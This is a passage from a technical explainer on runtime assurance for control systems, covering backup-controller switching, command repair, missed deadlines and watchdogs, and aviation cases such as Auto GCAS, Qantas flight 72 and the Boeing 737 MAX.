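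Calling an incident a save means judging what would have happened without the backup controller, and that judgement is fairly reliable when the pilot was unconscious. In two later cases over Nevada, the pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, but the Air Force Safety Center, quoted by Futurism, concluded that their own actions would have come too late.

Tests before the system entered service included 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If these were independent trials, the failure rate would be below about 0.2 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. But recoveries on the same flight share an aircraft, a map and the weather, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths from flying into the ground. The tests alone could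 not establish that figure, because it also depends on how often the system is off or unable to act.

### Returning control

A backup that levels the wings cannot complete a mission, so most systems eventually need to return control to the main controller. In the original Simplex design, the main controller stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. A monitor could instead return control as soon as the main controller's next command looked safe, but the two controllers might then alternate rapidly, which engineers call chattering. Chattering wears out actuators and makes the ride unpleasant. Auto GCAS avoids it by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft's path is clear of the terrain.

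Phan and colleagues use a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. They test a small simulated rover with distance sensors that drives to a target among 12 round obstacles. Its top speed is 0.8 metres per second and its strongest braking is 1.6 metres per second squared, so it can stop within 20 centimetres. With the margins they add, the backup takes over when the rover is at top speed and its next step would bring it within 41 centimetres of an obstacle. The backup brakes to a halt, turns to a randomly chosen safe direction and drives off, starting over if the rover gets too close to an obstacle again. Control returns only when every obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away. For the artificial pancreas, the monitor simulates the neural network for several steps and returns control if it would not have to switch to the backup again in that time.

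The condition for returning control to the network affects performance but not safety, as long as the monitor never returns control in a state where it would immediately have to take control back. If the network still makes the same mistakes, the rover will soon need its backup controller again.

### Retraining the main controller

The Neural Simplex Architecture retrains the network while the backup controller is in charge. The network keeps calculating commands, but the plant does not carry them out. A simulation predicts where each command would have led, and the training program scores it. For the rover, a command that would have required the backup scores −20,000. Reaching the target scores 10,000, and every other step loses points based on the remaining distance to the target.

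Phan and colleagues started the rover from 10,000 random positions. The backup took over in 456 of these trips, for a total of 70,974 control steps, and the network received one training update per step. They then tested the network without its backup on 1,000 new starts.

| Result in 1,000 trips | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After about 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
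| Would have needed the backup | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

Dangerous commands kept falling as the number of updates grew, but at first more trips ran out of time. Three million more samples of ordinary training helped less than the 71,000 updates. A likely reason is that the retraining concentrates on situations the rover meets. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so these figures measure improvement on a familiar course.

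For the artificial pancreas, the researchers deliberately undertrained the first network. The backup had to intervene in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The network gave an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. But the backup turns the pump off, which protects only against low blood glucose. Nothing then stops glucose from rising too high, so a patient could not remain on this backup for long.

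Another experiment, relevant to both repair and switching, compared two ways of training a network to balance a pendulum. In one, the training program replaced each dangerous command with a safe one and trained the network on the replacement. In the other, it trained the network on the dangerous command, with a large penalty. Networks trained the first way gave an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 test runs, while those trained the second way never did. Both results held for two training algorithms. If a program corrects a network's mistakes without training the network on them, the network may never learn to avoid them.

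### What the aviation standard requires

The main industry standard for such systems is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), from the international standards organisation ASTM. It describes how makers of uncrewed aircraft can use a function, such as a neural network, that they cannot certify by the usual methods. They surround the function with four trusted parts: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and at least one recovery function, which is the standard's term for the backup.

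The monitor must continuously evaluate the behaviour of the aircraft, the unproven function, or both. When necessary, it selects a recovery function or returns control to the main function. The recovery function must produce outputs intended to keep the aircraft in a safe state. A human may serve as either the main controller or the backup.

ASTM distinguishes two limits. The aircraft is unsafe beyond the outer limit, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole system. The monitor switches to the backup controller at the inner limit. In the car example, the outer limit is the wall, and the inner limit is set back from it by the stopping distance plus the distance the car covers before the next check.

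All four trusted parts must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment sets. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped write the standard and described it in draft, explain that this is the level the unproven function would have needed. If a neural network's failure could destroy the aircraft, its monitor and backup must meet the strictest level. The cost of certification therefore moves from the complex part to the simpler ones, and the maker can later update the network with less recertification.

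Designs that switch to a backup controller require a monitor and a usable backup at every operating point of the main controller, though the backup may perform worse. A designer who finds a gap, such as a speed at which the backup cannot turn tightly enough, has to develop another backup or prohibit the main controller from flying at that speed.

The designer chooses what the backup does, and it can even be a halt. Nagarajan and colleagues describe, for example, a German design for a cargo drone that flies over unpopulated land. If the drone leaves its permitted area, the backup ends the flight before the drone can reach people on the ground. The drone may be lost, but that is acceptable under the risk assessment for the operation.

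### What NASA's proof covers

NASA researchers have verified the Simplex pattern with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The work appears in a 2024 conference paper by Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. They proved that the whole system stays safe if three statements hold:

1. The system starts in a safe state, in which either the main controller may run or the backup can take over.
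2. While the main controller runs between two checks, the system stays safe, and if the monitor then has to switch, the backup can still take over.
3. Once the backup has taken over, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

If control can also return, the designer has to show that the main controller's own condition holds whenever the backup gives up control.

The general proof does not depend on how the main controller works. An engineer still has to prove the three statements for a particular aircraft, which requires assuming that the monitor checks at least once in every interval τ, that the main controller stays within known speed limits, and that the backup behaves as its equations describe.

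One of the paper's examples is a drone that follows another and must keep a distance *D*. The leader may be as slow as *V*<sub>min</sub> and the follower as fast as *V*<sub>max</sub>, and the follower can brake at *A*. Writing Δ for *V*<sub>max</sub> − *V*<sub>min</sub>, the gap at each check has to exceed

*D* + Δτ + Δ²/2*A*

because the follower closes in at full speed until the next check and then needs room to brake. With *D* = 20 metres, Δ = 10 metres per second, *A* = 5 metres per second squared and checks every half second, that is 35 metres. The formula printed in the paper gives only 29.4 metres, and its result falls as the checks become less frequent, which cannot be right. It is probably a misprint, since the theorem prover worked from separate files that NASA has published. Anyone who builds such a monitor should take the condition from those files and confirm that it describes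 the intended aircraft.

Another example keeps a fixed-wing drone inside a circular airspace. The main controller may fly the drone within an inner circle. If the drone leaves that circle, the backup turns it anticlockwise until it faces the centre, then flies it there. Suppose the drone's speed is at most 20 metres per second along each map axis, it turns at 0.2 radians per second, and the monitor checks once a second. The paper's formulas then require an inner circle with a radius of more than 400 metres and a surrounding ring about 311 metres wide. At that minimum size, the main controller can use less than a third of the airspace. A backup that could turn either way might need less room, but its proof would be longer.

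The researchers also proved a rule for returning to the condition under which the main controller may fly. The rule shows only that at least one possible run of the backup gets there, not that every run does. The equations leave out wind and measurement errors, and the paper explicitly sets aside the difficulties of using such a system in industry.

### Switching compared with repair

The two methods intervene differently in the example of the car and the wall. The table lists the command that reaches the car when it is travelling at 20 metres per second and the main controller outputs 0 to hold that speed. The switching monitor checks ten times a second, and the two repair filters use the barrier condition described earlier.

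| Distance to the wall | Switching | Repair, γ = 2 | Repair, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 m | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 50 m | 0 | 0 | −3.75 |
| 45 m | 0 | −2.5 | −4.4 |
| 41 m | −5 | −4.5 | −4.9 |

Switching to the backup leaves the main controller's commands unchanged for longest, then applies full braking within a single control period. Repair starts earlier and builds up gradually, which is gentler on passengers and machinery. A designer can soften a switch by blending the two controllers' commands near the limit, but the system then intervenes earlier, as repair does.

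Once a safety system intervenes, switching to a backup controller usually reduces performance more than repairing the command does. A repaired command stays as close to the main controller's command as safety permits, whereas a backup generally ignores that command. In the rover trips where the backup took over, it was in control for an average of 156 steps, longer than a typical trip without it. Losing a few seconds of the mission hardly matters for an F-16 about to hit the ground, but a delivery drone that switched to its backup every few minutes would not be much use.

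Switching is generally easier to prove safe than a barrier filter, because the plant receives only commands that have passed the monitor's check or come from the backup. A barrier filter can send any command in a range, so the designer has to show that it will always find one that satisfies the condition. This advantage shrinks when a system has several backups. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a virtual fence, this design may fly it through the fence to avoid the ground. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

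Both methods depend on a correct model, and a late intervention leaves less room for error. If a wet road limits braking to 3 metres per second squared but both methods are still set for 5, the car that switches at 41 metres hits the wall at about 12 metres per second. The car with the filter at γ = 0.5, which starts slowing at 80 metres, hits it at about 5 metres per second. Switching at 67 metres would prevent the collision, but on a dry road the backup would then intervene 27 metres earlier than necessary.

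## What should the system do when a computation does not finish in time?

Repair and switching both begin with a command that a monitor can check. If the controller is still computing when its command is due, there is nothing to check or correct. The system still has to send something to the plant and decide what to do with the unfinished computation.

### Why computations run late

A deadline is the latest time a computation can deliver its output, usually the end of the control period. To guarantee in advance that a program will meet its deadlines, engineers need to know its worst-case execution time, which is the longest it can take on a given processor.

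One processor usually runs several tasks, which are programs that repeat at fixed intervals. The task with the shortest period often has the highest priority and can interrupt the others. De Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, describe the classic test for this arrangement. If *C*<sub>i</sub> is a task's worst-case execution time and *T*<sub>i</sub> its period, every task finishes in time as long as

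*C*₁/*T*₁ + *C*₂/*T*₂ + … + *C*<sub>n</sub>/*T*<sub>n</sub> ≤ 0.69

Three tasks that need 2 of every 10 milliseconds, 5 of every 25 and 10 of every 50 together use 60 per cent of the processor, so they pass the test. But the result holds only if the tasks stay within those execution times. If the first task gets stuck in an endless loop, it misses its own deadline and keeps the other two from running.

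Many products leave less room than this. Maggio, Hamann and colleagues (2020) report in *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* that manufacturers often aim for a load above 80 per cent to save money, and plan with average running times plus a safety margin. A burst of interrupts can then make several computations in a row run late. An industry survey cited in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Control Systems Subject to Bursts* (Vreman, Cervin and Maggio, 2021) found that a significant share of systems with deadline misses have blackouts that can last more than ten periods.

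Accepting a few missed deadlines can also be sensible, because a controller that runs every 10 milliseconds and is sometimes late may control the plant better than one that runs every 20 milliseconds and is always on time.

### The late task and the missing command

Engineers mainly consider three ways to treat the late task:

- **Kill:** the system ends the computation at its deadline and starts a new one with fresh measurements.
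- **Skip:** the late computation continues into the next period, and the system leaves out the one that was due to start then.
- **Queue:** the late computation continues, and the next one starts as soon as it finishes.

Killing the task is halting in the narrowest sense. It is simple in principle, but the task may already have changed some of its stored values, and Maggio and colleagues consider it risky to undo those changes. The new computation may also run late, because it starts from similar measurements. *A Controller Synthesis Framework for Weakly-Hard Control Systems* (Seidel, Maggio and Allgöwer, 2026) reports that common operating systems do not offer killing as a ready-made option, so most controllers let a late computation finish. Skipping the next computation then gives an overloaded processor some relief, whereas queueing it adds more work.

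Meanwhile the plant needs a command. The usual choices are to hold the last one or to send zero. A small example shows how they differ. Let *x* be a deviation that the controller should bring to zero, and suppose it grows by a fifth in each period without control:

*x*(next) = 1.2*x* + *u*

The controller's command is *u* = −0.7*x*, so each command that arrives on time halves the deviation. The deviation starts at *x* = 1, so the first command is −0.7 and the deviation falls to 0.5. The next three computations miss their deadlines.

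| | No misses | Hold the last command | Send zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first command | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One period later | 0.25 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Two periods later | 0.125 | −0.82 | 0.72 |
| Three periods later | 0.0625 | −1.684 | 0.864 |

After one miss, holding the old command is clearly better than sending zero. The old command is twice as strong as it should be, but it pushes in the right direction. By the second miss the deviation has changed sign, so the same command now pushes it further from zero. Sending zero also lets the deviation grow, but only by a fifth per period.

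Because the example starts at 1, the table also gives the factor by which each pattern multiplies any deviation. If a cycle of one on-time command and three misses repeats forever, holding multiplies the deviation by −1.684 per cycle, so it grows without limit. Sending zero multiplies it by 0.864, so it slowly shrinks, but a fourth miss would raise that factor to 1.037 and the deviation would grow. This plant therefore tolerates two consecutive misses when holding and three when sending zero.

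These figures assume that the system kills late tasks. If it lets them finish, their commands are based on old measurements. The first late computation used a measured deviation of 0.5, so its command is −0.35. If that command arrives one period late, after the held command has moved the deviation to −0.1, it moves the deviation to −0.47. A command computed from the new measurement would have been +0.07 and would have moved the deviation to −0.05.

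### How many misses a controller can tolerate

In a plant with several variables, matrices replace these factors. Maggio and colleagues write one matrix for each permitted pattern, which consists of zero to *n* misses followed by an on-time command. They then estimate the joint spectral radius, the fastest average growth that any endless sequence of these patterns can cause. The system is stable if and only if this number is below 1. No algorithm can decide that in every case, but software usually finds close upper and lower bounds.

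They applied the method to a mathematical model of an unstable plant, comparable to a Segway, and to a model of an electric motor for power steering. The table gives the number of consecutive missed deadlines for which they could guarantee stability.

| Command and late task | Unstable plant (10 ms period) | Steering motor (10 µs period) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, kill | 1 | any number |
| Zero, skip | 1 | 17 |
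| Zero, queue | 1 | 1 |
| Hold, kill | 5 | 2 |
| Hold, skip | 2 | 1 |
| Hold, queue | 0 | 0 |

The motor settles without control, so zero works well there. The unstable plant does better with holding, unlike the small example above. The difference probably comes from the size of the corrections. One command reduces the deviation in this plant's unstable variable by only about 14 per cent, and the deviation grows by 10.5 per cent per period without control. Two periods at zero are therefore enough to undo the correction, while a held command takes several periods to overshoot.

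Stability alone is a low standard, since a stable plant can still swing a long way before it recovers. Vreman and colleagues measured this on a Furuta pendulum, a rod balanced upright by a rotating arm. They interrupted the controller for 20 periods, or 0.2 seconds, 500 times for each strategy, and scored the disturbance by a weighted sum of the squared errors and commands. The score peaked at 34 to 44 times its normal level when the system held the last command, and at about 4 times when it set the command to zero. The choice between killing and skipping made much less difference.

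In simulations of a standard set of 133 industrial plants, holding the last command gave faster recovery than setting the command to zero. Those plants are stable, and the simulated disturbances changed slowly, so the last command was still roughly right when the next ones failed to arrive. A designer therefore has to choose between holding and zeroing for each plant.

Engineers can also design the controller to account for missed deadlines. Seidel and colleagues designed controllers for a Furuta pendulum that may miss up to three of any five deadlines. One version adjusts its response to the number of deadlines it has just missed, and reacts more than twice as strongly to the pendulum's angle after three misses as after none. In 100 runs of about two minutes each, the system killed late tasks and held the last command. The new controllers kept the pendulum within about 11 degrees of upright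 all the time, even when misses came as often as the limit allowed. A standard optimal controller kept it there 52 per cent of the time, and an older controller 82 per cent. But when the system applied a zero command instead of holding the last one, and could miss up to seven deadlines in ten, the older controller did about as well as the new ones.

### A safe command just before the deadline

Holding the last command and sending zero both ignore the plant's current state, and both can be wrong near a safety limit. De Niza and colleagues propose a temporal enforcer, a short piece of verified code that sends a simple safe command if the main task has not finished in time. For their drone, the command is to hover.

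The enforcer needs guaranteed time of its own. The operating system gives the main task a budget equal to its stated worst-case execution time *C*. If the task uses this up, the system interrupts it and runs the enforcer, which needs at most *E*. The scheduler therefore reserves

*B* = *C* + *E*

in every period. With 7 milliseconds for the task and 1 for the enforcer, it reserves 8. The limit on the main task also protects the other tasks on the processor, because an endless loop can no longer take their time.

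The interrupted task may still finish in a later period, but its output will then be based on old sensor data. De Niza and colleagues let the designer decide what to do with that output. One cautious rule would be to discard it unless it passes a safety check against the drone's current position.

The researchers tested the temporal enforcer on a small Parrot drone inside a virtual fence. A person steered the drone with a game controller, and six cameras tracked its position. A second enforcer checked each movement command and replaced any that would take the drone across the fence. It used Z3, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true, and Z3's running time varied. The researchers stored earlier results to speed up the check but did not establish a guaranteed worst-case time. When Z3 took too long, the temporal enforcer made the drone hover, and the drone stayed inside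 the fence. They do not report how often Z3 took too long or how many flights they made.

Hovering is a safe command only because other software on the drone keeps it level. If that software misses its deadlines, the command does not help. An aeroplane needs a different safe command, such as a level turn away from the fence.

### Watchdogs and restarts

A temporal enforcer depends on a working operating system. If the operating system also hangs, a watchdog timer can still respond. This timer is a hardware counter that the program has to reset at regular intervals. If the counter runs out, the watchdog restarts the computer or starts a backup. It does not detect wrong commands that arrive on time. If a separate routine resets the counter, the control task can hang without triggering the watchdog.

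The plant receives no new commands until the counter runs out and the computer restarts. With a control period of 10 milliseconds, a watchdog set to 30 milliseconds and a restart that takes 50, the plant misses eight commands. Maggio and colleagues could guarantee the stability of their unstable plant for at most five missed commands when the last command was held. A watchdog set to 20 milliseconds and a restart that takes 30 would stay within that limit, with exactly five missed commands. Vreman and colleagues also cite work by Abdi and others on controllers that keep the plant within a safe region while the whole system restarts.

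A restart clears a backlog or corrupted memory, but it does not remove a design error, and it helps only if the computer can recover the data it needs. The Ariane 5 navigation units could not easily do that in flight.

During the landing on 20 July 1969, the Apollo 11 lunar module's computer reported five program alarms, each numbered 1201 or 1202. Adler, who worked on the lander's software, explains them in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* (1998). Every job needed one of seven small memory areas, and larger jobs also needed one of five bigger ones. Alarm 1202 meant that no small area was free, and alarm 1201 meant that no bigger area was free.

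In each case the software restarted the computer and resumed the essential programs, including descent engine steering and the astronauts' display, close to where they had stopped. The programmers had tested such restarts extensively, so mission control knew that the landing could continue.

Discover's *Apollo 11's "1202 Alarm" Explained* attributes the overload to the rendezvous radar, whose electronics sent the computer too many interrupt signals. The signals used about 13 per cent of its time. Adler, writing from memory, instead blames unnecessary radar jobs that the restart dropped. If the interrupts were the cause, restarting cleared the unfinished work but did not stop the signals, which would explain why the alarms kept returning.

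The restarts preserved control of the lander, but three alarms came within about 40 seconds late in the descent, the last at 770 feet. Neil Armstrong said afterwards that the alarms kept the crew's attention inside the cabin when they would normally have been studying the landing site.

### Does the repair itself finish in time?

A repair has to fit into the same control period as the command it corrects, and any added check uses time the controller might need. *REPOSE* (2026) addresses this problem for security checks in control systems by running a check only when a task behaves abnormally and relying on the plant's tolerance for a limited number of misses. This saves time on average, but a safety repair tends to take longest when something is wrong, which is when a late command does the most harm.

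The methods described in earlier sections differ a good deal in this respect:

| Method | Work in each control period | Is the running time predictable? |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping | Two comparisons | Yes |
| Shield built in advance | One step of a fixed circuit | Yes |
| Blending with a simulated backup | One simulation of fixed length | Yes, if the number of steps is fixed |
| Self-correcting layer | A search through combinations of rules | Under a millisecond on average, but longer in the worst case |
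| Quadratic program | Repeated steps towards the best command | Depends on the solver and the situation |
| Check with Z3 | A logical search | De Niza and colleagues found no guaranteed limit |

Engineers can cap the number of steps a quadratic program's solver takes. This makes the running time predictable, but the solver may stop before it finds a command that meets the safety conditions. For a single command, such as a car's acceleration, engineers can avoid this problem by calculating the safe limit directly with a formula. With several commands and conditions, there is often no formula that simple.

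Suppose the car driving towards a wall uses a solver anyway, and the solver overruns for one second. When the overrun starts, the car is 50 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 metres per second, and needs 40 metres to stop. If the system holds the last command, which was zero acceleration, the car gets too close to stop, as it did earlier with a control period of one second. If the control period is short and the system brakes fully as soon as the first result is late, the car stops with almost 10 metres to spare. Sending the controller's uncorrected command would be no better than holding, and could be worse if that command is to accelerate.

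The system should have a safe backup command ready before it starts looking for a better one. In a 20-millisecond control period, it might spend the first millisecond computing the backup command and give the controller and the solver until the 18th millisecond. If the solver has finished by then and its result passes the safety check, the system sends that result to the plant. Otherwise, it sends the backup command.

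The backup command must also work from the state the plant will have reached when the command takes effect. For the car, the designer has to add the distance travelled during the delay to the stopping distance.

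## How can a repair cause harm?

A repaired command can arrive on time, satisfy every written rule and still do more damage than no command at all. The controller that commanded 3 in the aileron example has a fault that nobody has located yet. Clamping makes that command legal but leaves the faulty program in control. Its next command may be a wrong but ordinary-looking 0.6, which will pass every check. Halting prevents this by stopping the program from issuing more commands.

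Repair also adds a second program with direct access to the actuators. Its rule may be wrong or incomplete, its sensors may be faulty, and it may pick a command that is right for this step but leaves no safe command later. If it works well, it may hide a fault that engineers should have found. If the controller receives no report that its command was changed, it may counteract the correction. A repair function therefore needs its own safeguards, although halting remains unsafe for a machine that cannot fly or steer without its controller.

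### Programs that invent missing values

In 2004, Martin Rinard and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described failure-oblivious computing, a bold form of repair that keeps ordinary software running through memory errors. Such an error occurs when a program reads or writes beyond the memory it has reserved. The program may then crash, or it may overwrite other data, which attackers can exploit. Rinard's compiler adds checks to memory accesses, so the program discards any write outside the reserved area and makes up a value for any read outside it. The made-up values cycle through small integers, so a loop searching for a particular character eventually finds it and ends.

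The researchers tried this on five widely used programs, including the Apache web server and the mail programs Sendmail, Pine and Mutt, with inputs that triggered known errors. Versions that stopped at the first error left their users without service. The failure-oblivious versions kept running after the same inputs and handled later requests correctly. In Mutt, for example, the discarded writes cut short the name of a mail folder. The mail server returned an error because no folder had the shortened name, and Mutt's normal error handling dealt with it.

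Rinard and colleagues attribute this success to the short distance that errors travel in a server. A server handles each request mostly separately, so a wrong value in one rarely affects the next. But in a control loop, a wrong command moves the plant, and every later command has to start from that new state. Suppose a program tries to read a bank angle of 40 degrees and the repair supplies an invented value of 1 instead. One degree is an ordinary bank angle, so no range check rejects it, and the controller stops levelling the wings.

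Whether an invented value causes harm depends on what uses it, and the compiler does not take that into account. On Ariane 5, an invented value for the horizontal bias would have been harmless. But the rocket swerved because its main computer treated a diagnostic pattern, which was in effect also an invented value, as attitude data.

### Rules that leave something out

A repair can follow its rule and still cause an accident that the rule doesn't cover. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) examines a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies one aircraft, the wingman, into formation with a crewed leader. A barrier filter keeps the wingman inside a virtual fence and away from the leader. If the filter enforced only the fence rule, its smallest correction at the fence might turn the wingman into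 the leader's path. Under the network's original command, the wingman would have crossed the fence but avoided the collision.

Engineers usually respond by looking for missing rules before the flight. Using the study's method, they examine every command in the system and identify when it would be dangerous to give it, omit it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. A repair is a command, so they can examine it the same way. For example, a turn away from the fence is dangerous if the leader is on that side, or if the turn ends before the wingman is flying parallel to the fence. The engineers then have to turn each finding into a requirement. More rules also make contradictions more likely, and a contradiction makes the self-correcting layer abstain and can leave a barrier filter without a solution.

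Sometimes both the controller and the safety rule are learned neural networks. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, treat both as possibly wrong. While the system runs, their monitor checks whether the learned safety rule, a barrier function, meets the conditions required of barrier functions. When a check fails, the states involved become new training data for both networks, and the cycle repeats until the monitor finds no more violations. The method does not need a model of the plant, but without one it cannot guarantee that the final barrier function is correct in states the system never visited.

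### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it abruptly pitched down until its nose pointed 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The dive threw almost everyone without a fastened seat belt against the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's official report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the dive to false sensor data and a gap in the software that was supposed to filter it.

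The A330 carries three units that supply its flight control computers with speed, altitude and angle of attack. One of the units had begun sending brief false values, or spikes, which it marked as valid. The computers compared the three angles of attack 25 times a second. For their calculations they normally used the average of units 1 and 2, with these precautions:

- If unit 1 or unit 2 strayed too far from the middle one of the three values, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
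- If a unit stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected it for the rest of the flight.
- When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next average of units 1 and 2 without comparing it with unit 3. They also lifted their usual limit on sudden changes for that one sample.

A single spike therefore had no effect. But if a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers used it directly in the calculation. Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation with a true angle of 2.3 degrees and a spike of 50.6 degrees, which gave an average of about 26 degrees. The computers responded as they would to an approaching stall. Two protective functions together moved the elevators, the surfaces that raise or lower the nose, by 10 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's stick did not affect the aircraft's pitch.

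The filter had handled almost all the other spikes on that flight, and the ATSB found no other such dive in over 28 million flight hours of the A330 and the related A340. Removing the filter would have exposed the computers to every spike. Airbus had introduced the flaw in the early 1990s, when it redesigned the filter to fix a problem found in flight tests of the first version. Reviews, simulations and a safety assessment did not reveal the new flaw.

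In hindsight, several simple checks would have prevented the dive or weakened it, such as a limit on how fast each unit's value may change, or a comparison between the angle of attack and the aircraft's pitch. The ATSB points out that every added check also makes the software more complex and can introduce new errors. After the accident, Airbus improved the repair by redesigning the filter again. It could not stop using the angle of attack, because this flight control system needs accurate values to work properly.

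### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. In tight turns and near a stall, they make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack is high. MCAS adds its own command to the pilot's, so it is not strictly a repair of a faulty command, but it raises the same question of what an automatic correction does when its data are wrong.

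The original MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor. If that sensor falsely indicated a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in level flight. According to the FAA (2020), it moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full command took about nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but when they released the switches, MCAS reset and gave another full command five seconds later. Nothing limited the total movement from repeated commands. After several commands, the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the elevators alone.

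Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. On the aircraft's previous flight, the sensor had also given false readings and MCAS had also moved the stabiliser. That crew switched off the stabiliser's motor, which disabled MCAS, and landed safely at their destination. The FAA concluded from this that an average crew could cope with the failure, and on 7 November 2018 it ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people.

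The procedure had made safety depend on how quickly a crew recognised the fault among many other warnings. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced that order with one that required new flight control software. The new MCAS reads both sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees, it does not activate, and the pilots see a failure message that requires no action. It can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high. It also limits how far it moves the stabiliser, so that the pilots can still control the aircraft's pitch with the elevators.

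The last two changes limit the correction, but when a sensor is faulty, the software now halts the correcting function automatically, as the crew of the earlier Lion Air flight did by hand. Halting is acceptable because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. Boeing and the FAA confirmed in tests that the aircraft's basic behaviour in a stall meets the rules with and without MCAS, and the lighter column affects only situations outside normal flight. Premise 2 of the argument against halting is false here, because the aircraft is not unsafe without this output. It would be unsafe without its elevators, but the redesign leaves those working.

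### How much false data can a monitor tolerate?

Two sensors can reveal a disagreement but cannot settle it. If one reads 2 degrees and the other 26, either could be right. A third sensor settles the matter if at most one of the three is wrong. In general, if up to *q* sensors may be wrong and all of them measure the same quantity, identifying the true value requires at least

2*q* + 1

sensors. With four sensors and two possible faults, the readings might be 2, 2, 26 and 26, and no program could tell which pair to believe.

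Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, proves a broader version of this rule for monitors that switch to a backup. The measurements may be of different quantities, such as the loads in neighbouring cells of a mobile network, and an attacker may control any *q* of them. A monitor that may intervene only when the plant is actually close to a limit can guarantee safety if and only if the measurements over time still determine the state after any 2*q* of them are removed. The proof that this condition is necessary constructs two histories, one safe and one unsafe, whose true values differ in 2*q* measurements. The attacker falsifies half of these in one history and the other half in the other, so that both histories produce identical readings.

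A monitor that cannot tell the two histories apart can still prevent an accident by switching to the backup whenever *any* state that fits the readings is too close to the limit. In Al-Eryani's simulation, the plant was unsafe beyond a value of 1. A monitor that accepted the attacker's harmless explanation never switched, and the value reached 52.9. A monitor using the cautious rule switched at the 13th step and kept the value below 0.6. But this rule creates an availability problem, because the attacker can force the backup to take over at will by driving the plant close enough to the limit.

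Designers can help the monitor tolerate more false measurements in two ways. The first, which sometimes works, is to have it determine only as much of the state as it needs to decide whether a safety limit is in danger. The second, which helps even more, is to use measurements that an attacker cannot reach. In one configuration, a third trusted counter raised the number of corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six.

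Al-Eryani uses a simplified linear model of a radio network, so the figures do not carry over to aircraft. The proof that the condition is sufficient also assumes measurements without noise. The negative result holds even with noise, provided the untrusted controller can drive the plant into the hidden unsafe state. It matters as much for repair as for switching, because a filter may have no way to tell which command needs correcting if the readings fit both a safe and an unsafe state.

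The two aircraft fit the simple sensor count well. The 737 MAX has two sensors, so when they disagree its software cannot identify the faulty one and disables MCAS. The A330 had three units and only one was faulty, so the computers had enough information to reject the spike, but they failed because they did not use the third value at the decisive moment. Airbus had also recognised that two units with the same error could outvote the correct one, but judged a simultaneous failure extremely improbable. That judgement is reasonable for independent faults, but it hardly applies to an attacker or a common cause such as ice on several probes.

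### A safe step into a trap

A repair can fail even with perfect data and a correct rule if it checks only one step ahead. Suppose an aircraft flies up a valley at 60 metres per second, and a filter corrects any command that would bring it too close to the sides. The valley is 1,500 metres wide and narrows by 100 metres per kilometre. With a bank of 30 degrees, the aircraft turns with a radius of about 640 metres, so it needs about 1,270 metres of width to turn back. After 2.3 kilometres, or 38 seconds, the valley is too narrow for that turn. The filter detects no problem for a long time afterwards because the aircraft is still far from both sides. It makes small, correct adjustments until there is no room left. Halting the main controller early and switching to a backup that turned the aircraft round would have avoided this.

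Yu and colleagues describe the same weakness in simple monitors, which report a violation only after it has happened. One of their two monitors therefore estimates how much time remains before the system breaks a safety limit or a condition of the barrier function, and warns when that time falls below a threshold. In the valley, this monitor would need to measure the time until a turn becomes impossible. The time until the aircraft hits a rock face is longer, so it would overstate how long the aircraft has left to turn.

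A stronger safeguard is to accept a command only if an escape would still be possible afterwards. Shields and filters that simulate a backup manoeuvre work this way. In the valley, such a filter would simulate the turn back and begin it while there is still room. This protection depends on the map and the model of the turn, so the simulated escape could be useless if a ridge is missing from the map or the model ignores a tailwind.

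### When the controller does not know about the change

Many controllers add up past errors so that they can remove a small deviation that persists. This running sum, the integral, is useful only if the plant receives the controller's commands. Suppose a car has a set speed of 30 metres per second but is stuck behind a truck travelling at 20. Its speed controller commands the acceleration

*u* = 0.2*e* + *I*

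where *e* is the set speed minus the actual speed. The integral *I* starts at zero and grows by 0.02*e* every second. A safety filter changes the command to zero to keep the car behind the truck.

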